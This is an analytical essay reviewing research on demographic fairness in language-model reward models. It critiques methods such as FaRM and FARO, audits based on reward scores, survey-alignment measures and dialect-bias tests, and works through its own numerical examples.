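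Li and colleagues also say that larger models tend to be fairer, though they warn that differences in training data confound the comparison. I don't think the numbers support even this qualified claim. Averaged over the nine attributes, the disparity is 5.9 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 5.5 for the 3-billion one, between 4.4 and 6.4 for the 7- and 8-billion ones, 6.6 for the 13-billion one and 5.0 for the 27-billion one. The 27-billion model also has the largest religion gap of any model.

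### Answers written in a group's name

The same study includes a test that uses no human choices. Li and colleagues took questions from a collection of 710 controversial topics, such as whether to ban abortion or legalise internet gambling. They told a language model such as GPT-4o to imagine being a member of a given group and answer in at most 50 words. They then compared the average reward for each group's answers.

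Answers in the name of non-religious people had an average score of −6.33, compared with −7.08 for Muslims and −7.23 for Buddhists. Answers in the name of non-binary people averaged −6.02, compared with −5.47 for women and −5.57 for men. By location, average scores ranged from −5.30 for the United States to −6.10 for Latin America and the Caribbean. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.9, such as that between the non-religious and Buddhist answers, gives the higher-scoring answer a 71% chance of being preferred.

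These scores measure how the reward model rates answers based on GPT-4o's idea of a Buddhist. Real Buddhists might write different answers, and might not prefer the one GPT-4o wrote for them. The results also depend on how the instruction describes the group. Answers for someone in Asia ranked third of ten locations, while answers for someone of Asian ethnicity ranked fifth of seven ethnicities, behind white, Black, Hispanic and mixed. Li and colleagues conclude from the location scores that the models align well with Asian perspectives, but the ethnicity scores don't support this.

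As a check, Li and colleagues scored statements on civic topics from CIVICS, a dataset drawn largely from governments and other institutions in several countries. Statements from Italy averaged 2.24, and those from Canada and Australia averaged about 0.7. The researchers read this as confirming a regional bias. The averages do differ by country, but Canada scored second worst here, while Northern America scored second best when GPT-4o wrote the answers. The statements also differ in subject and style, and reward scores for different texts on different topics have no common zero point.

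### Repairing the model with FaRM

Li and colleagues propose a repair that builds on the second test. Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM) takes pairs of answers written in the names of different groups, keeps the pairs that the original model scored very differently, and continues training to bring the scores together. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\theta^{(0)}$ for their original values, the loss is

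$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a^1) - r_\theta(x,a^2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta^{(0)}\|^2$$

The first term is the average squared difference between the two groups' scores. The second penalises any change to the parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Li and colleagues point out that a model giving every answer the same reward $c$ makes the first term zero, since $(c-c)^2 = 0$ for every pair. With $\lambda = 0$, nothing in the loss would prevent this, and with $\lambda = 1$, the original model would stay as it was. If ties are broken at random, a constant reward also has zero agreement disparity, like the random ranking above. But it is useless for training, because the policy would stay the same as the starting model and keep any leanings it had.

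The results for two models were:

| | Gemma, 2 billion: before | After | Llama, 3 billion: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average agreement disparity | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Mean squared reward difference | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
| Chat score | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Hard chat score | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety score | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
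| Reasoning score | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

Li and colleagues describe the drop in performance as a slight compromise of about 8%. If the scores are percentages of test pairs ranked correctly, as is usual, the Gemma model's errors on chat doubled from 5.6% to 11.2%, and the Llama model's more than doubled. I think this is a large loss to accept for closing a gap of about two and a half points.

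FaRM reduces disparity with less damage to the chat score than uniform noise would cause. Replacing a random share $m$ of the Gemma model's rankings with coin tosses would move every agreement rate towards 50% and multiply every disparity by $1-m$. Getting from 0.059 to 0.034, as FaRM did, would take $m = 0.42$, which would cut the chat score to about 76. FaRM cut it only to 88.8. But FaRM might still have made the model score answers on controversial topics almost equally, with little effect on ordinary chat. The typical reward difference between two groups' answers fell from about 0.73 to 0.28, which lowers the favoured answer's chance of winning from 67% to 57%.

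Li and colleagues say that agreement improved for groups the model had served badly and may have fallen slightly for others. They don't report figures for each group, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. They also compared several values of $\lambda$ on the test data and reported the best result, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

FaRM's first term pushes the scores of the two answers in a pair together. This is appropriate if the answers are equally good and differ only in viewpoint, but the term does the same even if they also differ in accuracy or quality.

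### Criteria from lending and sentencing

Researchers developed definitions of fairness for predictions about people long before reward models existed. For example, a lender might predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Let $A$ be the applicant's group, $Y$ whether the person would in fact repay, and $\hat{Y}$ the lender's decision, where 1 means approval.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and the same proportion of applicants at random in the other. And if the groups repay at different rates, a lender who predicted every applicant's repayment correctly would violate it.

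Hardt and his co-authors propose equalized odds instead, which requires approval rates to be equal across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. In symbols, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)$ for $y = 0$ and $y = 1$. A perfect predictor always satisfies this criterion, but so does a lender who approves everyone, because the criterion does not require accurate predictions.

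In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. They imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so pricing by colour would overcharge them even though the insurer never looks at race. Checking for counterfactual fairness here requires a causal model of how race, temperament and car colour affect one another.

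### How FARO adapts them

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applies all three criteria to reward models with a training method called FARO. For each preference pair, let $p$ be the Bradley–Terry probability that the model gives to the answer the annotator chose.

Let $S$ be a sensitive attribute such as gender, which should not affect the result, and $U$ an unrestricted attribute such as age, which may. Choi and colleagues define $Y = 1$ if the model ranks the chosen answer first and $Y = 0$ otherwise. Their three criteria compare averages of $p$. In the 80/20 example, with $S$ as the annotator's group, they give very different results:

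| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Largest gap in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Average $p$ | 38 points |
| Equalized odds | Average $p$ where the model is right, and average $p$ where it is wrong | 0 points |
| Counterfactual fairness | Average $p$ among annotators with the same $U$ | 38 points, if $U$ has no bearing on the choice |

The 38-point gap between the groups arises because the model assigns $a$ a probability of 74%. Group A's members choose $a$ 90% of the time, so the model assigns their choices an average probability of $0.9 \times 0.74 + 0.1 \times 0.26 = 0.69$. For group B, the average is 0.31.

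FARO's demographic parity is a softer version of equal agreement rates. In lending, demographic parity compares approval rates, whether or not the applicants deserved approval. Here $p$ always refers to the answer the annotator chose, so a high $p$ means a good prediction. Neither objection from the lending case applies, and a reward model that predicted every choice with certainty would pass. I think this is the most useful of the three criteria, but its name is misleading.

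The equalized odds version has a more serious problem, because a model can satisfy it while predicting one group's choices far worse than the other's. In the 80/20 example, the model correctly predicts 90% of group A's choices and 10% of group B's. It still satisfies the criterion exactly, because in both groups it gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.74 when it is right and 0.26 when it is wrong.

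This happens because $Y$ in the original definition is a fact about the world, such as whether the applicant repays, but in FARO it records whether the model's prediction was correct. Conditioning on it removes the difference in accuracy between groups that an audit is meant to detect. This leaves only a test of whether the model is equally confident across groups when it is right, and equally confident across groups when it is wrong.

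We can restore the original meaning by listing the two answers in random order and letting $Y$ record whether the annotator chose the first. When the annotator chose the first answer, the model then gives it an average probability of 0.69 for group A and 0.31 for group B, so the 38-point gap reappears. The order must be random because, if $a$ always came first, the model would give the first answer 0.74 every time and pass trivially, like the lender who approves everyone.

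FARO's counterfactual fairness compares different people, such as men and women of the same age. It does not measure how the model would have treated a given woman if she had been a man, which might have changed what she asked and which answer she liked. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) explains that the statistical comparison can't replace the causal one, because different causal models can fit the same data but imply different answers about which predictors are counterfactually fair. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, was answering a claim about ordinary demographic parity, but FARO's version also uses only observed averages, so "parity within age groups" would be a more accurate name.

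### Whose group is it?

Choi and colleagues allow $S$ to describe either the user or the content of the prompt, as in their example of a question about whether Alice or Bob is better at maths. The two readings test different things. Suppose half of the prompts are about women and half about men, and the same 80/20 mixture of annotators judges both. The average $p$ is then 0.62 for each kind of prompt. If $S$ is the sex of the person in the prompt, the model satisfies demographic parity exactly, but group B still gets the wrong ranking 90% of the time.

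*A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) distinguishes an annotator's group from the group that a text targets, and reports F1 for each pairing of the two. A baseline that modelled only the targeted group predicted the annotations substantially worse than one that modelled both.

The group can also belong to the answers. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) defines fairness for recommender systems this way. Users click on some items and not others, and the system should rank clicked items above unclicked ones equally often whichever group the clicked item belongs to. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) writes the accuracy across groups $G^1$ and $G^2$ as

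$$A_{G^1 > G^2} = P(\text{model ranks } d_1 \text{ above } d_2 \mid d_1 \text{ is more relevant},\ d_1 \in G^1,\ d_2 \in G^2)$$

and takes the difference between $A_{G^1>G^2}$ and $A_{G^2>G^1}$. This could be a useful addition to an audit of reward models. Suppose a model ranks pairs correctly 85% of the time when the annotator preferred a secular answer to a religious one, and 60% of the time in the opposite case. The 25-point difference shows the direction of its mistakes, which an agreement rate does not. Researchers could compute it separately for religious and non-religious annotators, provided someone first labels the answers.

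### Training under a constraint

FARO adds its fairness criteria to the usual loss and solves

$$\min_{\phi} \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathcal{L}(\phi) + \lambda^{\top} C(\phi)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, and $C$ measures how far each gap between groups exceeds its permitted size. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the reward model to lower the total for the current penalties $\lambda$. The second raises the penalty on any constraint that the model still violates and lowers it on the others. The method finally averages the parameters from all rounds.

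Two shortcuts make this practical. First, the constraints use the probability $p$ instead of a count of correct rankings, because a count doesn't change with small changes in the parameters and so provides no useful gradient for training. Second, the method compares each group with one reference group instead of with every other group, which reduces the number of comparisons for ten religions from 45 to 9. The drawback is that two groups can each be within 2 points of the reference group but 4 points apart.

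Choi and colleagues say that the gap in probabilities is an upper bound on the true violation. It is not an upper bound on the agreement disparity. In the 80/20 example, the gap in probabilities is 38 points and the agreement disparity is 80. If the constraint allows a gap of 10 points, the model can satisfy it by lowering the probability of $a$ from 0.74 to 0.56, which reduces the reward difference from 1.05 to 0.25. The model still ranks $a$ first, so the agreement disparity stays at 80 points.

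The constraint still helps group B. With an even starting model and $\beta = 1$, the policy would give $a$ 56% of the time instead of 74%. An agreement rate alone would not show this improvement.

### What the guarantee covers

The main theoretical result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the remaining violation is at most

$$\rho \;+\; c_1 R\,T^{-1/2} \;+\; c_2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)\,/\,m}$$

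Here $\rho$ is the error left by solving the first step only approximately, $R$ is the largest permitted penalty, $T$ is the number of rounds and $m$ is the amount of data from the smallest group. Both $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, except that $c_1$ may include slowly growing logarithmic factors. More computing shrinks the first two terms, but the last shrinks only with more data from the smallest group, and halving it takes four times as much data.

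The proof relies on convexity, which roughly means that averaging two good solutions gives another good one. Neural networks don't generally have this property, so the result does not cover the language models in the experiments. The result also bounds the violations of all three criteria at once, whereas the experiments impose one criterion at a time. In a test on census employment data, FARO trained an ordinary classifier. Imposing demographic parity cut the demographic parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007 but barely changed the equalized odds gap, which was 0.111 with the constraint and 0.112 without it.

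By a second theorem, a fair reward yields a policy at least as fair as an ordinary reward would, apart from a small error. The proof relies on the claim that smaller gaps in the reward always produce smaller gaps in the policy, but this leaves out the effect of the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives $a$ 26% of the time and $\beta = 1$. Training on the ordinary reward, with its difference of 1.05, yields a policy that gives $a$ and $b$ equally often, so each group gets its usual favourite half of the time. A constant reward, which counts as perfectly fair, leaves the policy at 26% for $a$, so group A gets its favourite 26% of the time and group B 74%. The theorem fails in this example if a policy's fairness means how often each group gets the answer it prefers.

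A weaker bound in the same paper is safer to rely on. If the violation is a difference in how often some event happens to each group, training can increase that difference by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_0)}$. So a policy that stays close to a fair starting model remains approximately fair.

### FARO's results

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM from three small language models and evaluated them mainly on BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes. Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer, and a model shows bias if it falls back on a stereotype instead of saying so. The bias scores on these questions were as follows, with zero meaning no bias:

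| Starting model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case. Accuracy on the same questions changed by less than 1.4 points for Gemma and Qwen and rose by 2 to 4 points for Phi-3. The equalized odds constraint helped least with all three models, which fits the weakness in its definition. This is not strong evidence, though, because the same constraint did best for two of the three models in a separate test of toxic text, in which the researchers used the reward model to choose among ten sampled responses.

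The paper compares its BBQ results with those of the original language model. A reward model trained on PRISM without any constraint would have been a better baseline, since preference training alone might reduce stereotyping. BBQ also has an answer key and concerns the people described in its questions, whereas PRISM's groups are the people who judged the answers. Neither BBQ nor the toxicity test measures whether any of those groups agrees with the model more than before. The paper does report reductions of 0.05 to 0.55 in its own measure of fairness violations, but without the starting levels it is hard to know how much unfairness remains.

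### Calibration and equal error rates

A well-known result about risk scores limits how many of these criteria a model can satisfy at once. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three fairness conditions for scores that predict, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend. The scores should be calibrated within each group, people who go on to reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. The paper proves that all three conditions can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

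*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives a simple formula for the yes/no case. If $q$ is the share of a group that reoffends and PPV is the share of people labelled high-risk who do so, the false positive and false negative rates satisfy

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

In the data behind a dispute about the American risk tool COMPAS, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If, in both groups, a high-risk label were right 60% of the time and the tool missed 35% of reoffenders, then by the formula the false positive rate would have to be 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

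Whether calibration conflicts with equal error rates on preference pairs depends on what counts as a positive. If the answers appear in random order and a positive is a choice of the first, every group has a base rate of 50%. Equal base rates are one of the theorem's two exceptions, so calibration and equal error rates are compatible. But a single reward model gives one probability per pair, whoever is judging. In the 80/20 example, no probability for $a$ can match both 90% and 10%. The only score that is calibrated for both groups is 0.5, because both orderings of the pair then get the same score and each group picks the first answer half of the time. A constant reward produces this score, which also equalises the error rates.

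The classical conflict returns if a positive has a fixed meaning. Suppose each pair contains a religious and a secular answer, and religious people choose the religious one 70% of the time, while non-religious people choose it 30% of the time. If the model can use only the annotator's group to predict the choice, it is calibrated when it gives the religious answer a probability of 0.7 for religious people and 0.3 for non-religious people. But then the average probability among people who choose the religious answer is also 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other, so a non-religious person who prefers religious answers gets much worse predictions. Better information about each person and prompt would narrow this difference. By the theorem, a calibrated model could eliminate it only by predicting every choice perfectly, which is impossible if people don't always make the same choice twice.

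Perfect fairness is always feasible under FARO's own criteria, because a constant reward sets $p$ to 0.5 on every pair and reduces all three gaps to zero. Choi and colleagues nevertheless remark that perfect fairness is often infeasible, citing Kleinberg and colleagues.

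## What do reward scores reveal about whose views a model favours?

Comparing reward scores takes less work than measuring agreement rates. Researchers give a reward model texts associated with different groups and check which texts score higher. But training on choices doesn't determine the scores' zero point for each prompt or their scale. A comparison that depends on either can find favouritism that doesn't affect anyone's answers, or miss favouritism that does.

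### The missing zero

Take any reward model $r$ and add a number $c(x)$ to its scores, where the number depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the answer. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the new reward difference is

$$[r(x,a)+c(x)]-[r(x,b)+c(x)] = r(x,a)-r(x,b)$$

Adding the same constant to the reward scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the difference between any two scores. The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from this difference alone, so its predictions and the training loss stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition that allows a different constant for each prompt.

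Suppose a model scores two answers to a physics question 5 and 4, and two answers to an economics question 2 and 1. In each pair, it gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred. The physics answers score 3 points higher on average, but subtracting 3 from both physics scores removes that gap without changing either prediction.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the constants don't change the ideal trained policy either. That policy weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so adding $c(x)$ multiplies the weight of every answer to question $x$ by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A reward model could therefore score every answer to an economics question far below every answer to a physics question and still produce the same chatbot.

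In practice, a reward model has a specific constant for each prompt, but that constant comes from the network's initial weights and how it generalises, not from the annotators' choices.

Developers can set a zero point for reward scores if they need one. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to take the median score of several reward models, which makes no sense if each model has its own constants. So they added a small penalty on $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$, which pulls the midpoint of each preference pair's scores towards zero. A score then measures how good an answer is compared with typical answers to the same prompt. Developers still can't use it to tell whether the physics answers are better than the economics ones.

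For that, annotators would have to compare answers to different prompts, which the theory allows, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes. Or they could rate single answers on a fixed scale. Eisenstein and colleagues note that models trained on such ratings don't have the problem. (Even a common zero across prompts wouldn't show that two people are equally satisfied with their answers, which is a separate difficulty.)

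Reward scores have no fixed zero. Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids that problem, but the size of a point can still vary. In theory, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another always has a 73% chance of being preferred. In practice, the chance depends on how the developers prepared the labels. Training on majority votes, for example, widens the reward difference even when people's preferences stay the same. A gap of half a point may therefore be large for one reward model and trivial for another.

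### Eight disciplines, eight reward models

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* compares average reward scores across different prompts, so the lack of a fixed zero point in those scores affects its main results. Using different prompts was sensible because different people ask about different things in real life, whereas many bias tests swap "he" for "she" in an otherwise identical question.

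They treated academic disciplines as occupational groups and collected 2,000 papers in each of eight disciplines from arXiv, an online research repository. Each prompt was a request for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the answer was the paper's real abstract. They argue that a fair reward model should give every discipline the same average score.

Because reward models use different scales, the study divides the largest gap between two disciplines' averages by the model's overall average. It also reports F statistics, which compare the variation between disciplines with the variation within them. The shares in the last column are calculated from these F statistics, assuming each model scored all 16,000 abstracts.

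| Reward model | Rank on RewardBench | Largest gap ÷ average score | Share of score variance between disciplines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 12.49% | 16% |
| ArmoRM | 2 | 9.78% | 3% |
| GRM | 8 | 82.09% | 6% |
| FsfairX | 12 | −111.52% | 9% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 16 | 39.53% | 6% |
| Tulu-13B | 19 | 262.89% | 14% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 22 | 110.63% | 11% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 87.46% | 18% |

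Dividing by the average removes the effect of scale, since doubling every score doubles both the gap and the average, but it makes the result depend on where zero falls. Suppose a model's average scores are 2 for physics and 1 for economics. The gap is 1 and the overall average is 1.5, so the measure is 67%. Adding 10 to every score makes it 9%, subtracting 1.4 makes it 1,000%, and subtracting 2 makes it −200%, yet none of these shifts changes which choices the model predicts. FsfairX has a negative result only because its average score is below zero, and Tulu's 262.89% could simply mean that its average is close to zero.

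The study concludes that the best reward models are also the fairest, because the two with the smallest percentages rank highest on RewardBench, a public test of how often reward models pick the better of two answers. But their developers trained both at least partly to predict ratings of single answers, so a score of zero from either model means something different than it does from a model trained only on choices between answers.

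Shifting or rescaling all of a model's scores doesn't change its variance shares, and by this measure Nemotron is second worst. The other seven models roughly follow the reported pattern, in which higher-ranked models show less variation between disciplines. This is weak evidence, because there are only eight models and Nemotron is a large exception.

The variance shares also don't remove the constants for individual prompts. If a model's constant tends to be lower for titles about economics, the economics average will be lower even if the model judges economics abstracts well.

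The study handles this by assuming that abstracts in every discipline are equally good, since experts wrote them all. Most of the abstracts are probably coherent and correct as a result, but that doesn't make them equally good answers to the prompt. Some titles reveal most of a paper's content and others hardly any. Abstracts in some fields are short and full of symbols, while others read like press releases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, found that biases towards length and towards the styles of particular models persist in five high-quality reward models. A reward model that gives higher scores to long answers would give lower scores to any discipline with short abstracts, even though experts wrote them.

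This would also explain why most of the models score the disciplines similarly. The disciplines' average scores under Nemotron correlate at 0.82 or more with those under five of the other seven models, which the researchers take as a sign of systemic bias. But a shared preference for length or style would produce the same correlations. The correlation is negative for the other two models, at −0.26 for ArmoRM and −0.74 for Eurus.

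A small change to the design would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could score two abstracts for each title, the real one and a copy with a deliberate error, and count how often the model scores the real one higher in each discipline. The constants would cancel, and the two abstracts would have nearly the same length and style. This would still measure how well the model judges economics rather than whether its scores reflect economists' preferences, but it would at least compare disciplines on something that affects training.

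### Turning rewards into opinions

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle, a computer scientist at Oxford, compares reward models with people's answers to survey questions. The reward model scores each possible answer $c$ to a question $q$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Elle treats these shares as the model's "opinion distribution" and compares them with the shares of a group's members who gave each answer. All the scores for one question share a prompt, so the missing zero does no harm here. The alignment between the model and a group is

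$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{D(q)}{D^*}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D(q)$ is the distance between the two distributions on a question and $D^*$ is the largest distance possible. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

For answers with a natural order, such as "very good" to "very bad", Elle uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each share of answers moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For answers without an order, Elle uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. This takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each distribution from the average of the two distributions, then the square root of the mean of those divergences.

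Suppose a question has three ordered answers and a model scores them 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A group's members split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To match them, we move 0.165 from the first answer to the second and then 0.110 from the second to the third, for a distance of 0.275. The largest possible distance is 2, so the alignment is $1 - 0.275/2 = 0.86$. Here is the same calculation for other rewards:

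| Rewards | Shares | Alignment (Wasserstein) | Alignment (Jensen–Shannon) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.301, 0.332, 0.367 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The first three models rank the answers in the same order as the group, but their alignment ranges from 0.72 to 0.99 only because their scores differ in scale. A model that gives every answer the same score has about the same alignment as the first. The last model ranks the answers backwards but has higher alignment than the second, because its scores are nearly equal.

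### Seven models and the American public

Elle applied this to seven open reward models in 2024. The main survey data came from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center opinion polls of Americans. Elle used 493 of its questions, with answers from 60 demographic groups. The study also used PRISM, but OpinionQA suits the method better because many people answered each of its questions, while most PRISM prompts have a single rater.

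On PRISM, the seven models' alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia-7B. Elle found that the choice of model affected alignment much more than the choice of group did. The worked example suggests that this may be due to the scale of each model's rewards, since doubling the rewards lowered the Jensen–Shannon alignment by 0.20, as much as the range between the models. These figures therefore can't show that Pythia-7B is closer to the participants' views than Beaver is.

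Elle puts more weight on how each model ranks the groups. The seven models ranked the OpinionQA groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means identical rankings). Agreement was high for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and low for education (0.42), ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). On PRISM the correlations were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the attribute. The models were closest to the views of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

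Even when groups are compared within one model, and so face the same reward scale, that scale can decide which group comes first. For example, a divided group might split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three answers, and a united group 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. Both groups rank the answers in the same order. If the model gives the answers rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, its alignment is 0.99 with the divided group and 0.72 with the united one. If the rewards are 4, 2 and 0, its alignment is 0.72 with the divided group and 0.98 with the united one.

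A reward model with small gaps between its scores will therefore appear to favour whichever groups give the most varied answers. This might explain part of the pattern Elle found. People with strongly liberal or conservative views, who presumably answer political questions more uniformly, were among the groups the models matched worst. If all seven models had fairly flat distributions on survey questions, they would rank the groups in similar orders even if they favoured none of the same opinions. Researchers could test this by rescaling each model's rewards to fit the whole population as closely as possible, then checking whether the order of the groups stays the same.

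The same paper includes tests that don't have this weakness. On BBQ and a similar dataset called StereoSet, Elle recorded only which of three answers each model scored highest, and that doesn't depend on the zero point or scale of the scores. The results varied a lot between models. Beaver never gave its highest score to the answer that the question can't be settled, while Pythia-1B usually did. On StereoSet, UltraRM preferred the stereotyped answer for every demographic group.

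Elle also tried to steer the models by telling them whose views to adopt. One method put a short self-description before the question, such as "I was born as a female". Another told the model to answer as a member of the target group, and a third inserted a survey question about the group's defining trait and its answer. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1), and in most cases the model matched the target group better without steering. On StereoSet, steering made Beaver and LLM-Blender more likely to prefer stereotyped answers.

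Part of the reason may be that a description of the user is in the prompt, so it can raise or lower the scores of all the answers equally without changing their ranking. The description is useful only if it changes the ranking, and training on anonymous choices does little to teach a reward model how preferences vary with the user.

### Do equal rankings give equal trained models?

Elle argues that the order of the groups matters more than the absolute figures because preference learning depends only on how a reward model ranks answers. According to *Reward Model Perspectives*, any two reward models with the same rankings will "yield the same outcomes" when developers train a language model on them. If this were true, the scale of rewards would cause problems only for auditors.

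In best-of-$n$ sampling, one common way of using a reward model, the language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Only the ranking matters, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give the same result as rewards of 4, 2 and 0.

When training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, doubling every reward changes the best policy. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and $\beta = 1$, the best policy for rewards of 2, 1 and 0 gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. For rewards of 4, 2 and 0, it gives them 87%, 12% and 2% of the time. A group that prefers the last answer gets it about a fifth as often after the doubling.

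The developers could undo this particular change by doubling $\beta$ as well, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters. But two reward models can also rank the answers identically and space their rewards differently. With rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, the policy gives the middle answer 44% of the time instead of 24%, and changing $\beta$ cannot undo this difference. Rankings determine the outcome of penalised training only in the limit where the penalty vanishes and the policy always gives the top answer.

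Elle's softmax is therefore the policy that training would produce with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives every response equal probability. With a different $\beta$ or starting model, the same reward model can produce a policy with a very different alignment score.

### The same text in two dialects

Another way to control for content is to write the same text in two dialects. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test 17 reward models on mainstream American English and African American English (which the paper calls African American Language). It used rules to translate 1,843 items from RewardBench, including each item's prompt, better answer and worse answer.

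All 17 models picked the better answer less often in the translated version. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and for 12 models the drop was statistically significant. This is a valid use of the scores, because each judgement compares two answers to the same prompt, so the scores' zero point and scale don't affect it.

Some individual errors were worrying. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, a model preferred the answer that refused, but in the translation, which mainly dropped a verb, it preferred the one that supplied a PIN.

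The drop's meaning for real speakers is less certain because no speaker wrote the translated texts. For one of the two rule sets, speakers had rated the translations 4.7 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural. The test also relies on the better answer staying better after translation. Some of the drop might come from odd spelling rather than dialect, and repeating the test with random typing errors would help separate the two.

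*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) ran such a control on language models, though not on reward models. Putting reasoning problems into African American English lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 points, while random letter changes and translations into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. So unfamiliar spelling is probably not the whole explanation.

Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models score answers in mainstream English higher than the same answers in African American English. They scored both versions against the same prompt, then divided the average gap by the standard deviation so that models with different score scales could be compared. When the prompts were in African American English, all 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was about as large when the prompts were in mainstream English.

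This result mostly did not replicate on text written by people. The researchers scored 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in African American English with rewrites in mainstream English. Six models significantly preferred the mainstream versions, nine preferred the originals and two showed no significant preference. The largest effect, 0.65, favoured African American English. These texts had no prompts, so the models scored them as answers to an empty message, which is unlike anything in their training. Still, the translation rules may partly explain the strong preference for mainstream English in the earlier result. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested language models themselves on real tweets and found that all six consistently preferred the mainstream version.

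The right result is also unclear. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Some of these speakers may therefore want a reward model that prefers answers in standard English. The drop in accuracy is easier to object to, because it means the model scores answers less reliably for people who write in African American English.

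Elle tested ten newer reward models in 2026 and found less consistent results. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem written in one dialect or the other. On average, the models scored the answer 0.43 points higher when a programming problem was in the mainstream dialect, but 0.08 points lower for logic problems and 0.14 points lower for planning problems. All the effects were small. Elle concludes that the models have an incoherent dialect bias.

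But here the answer stays the same and the prompt changes, so the gap includes the difference between two prompt constants. Unconstrained constants could produce an erratic pattern of small gaps like this one, and by the algebra above they would not affect the ideal trained policy. If the researchers had scored a right and a wrong answer to each version, as Mire and colleagues did, the constants would have cancelled.

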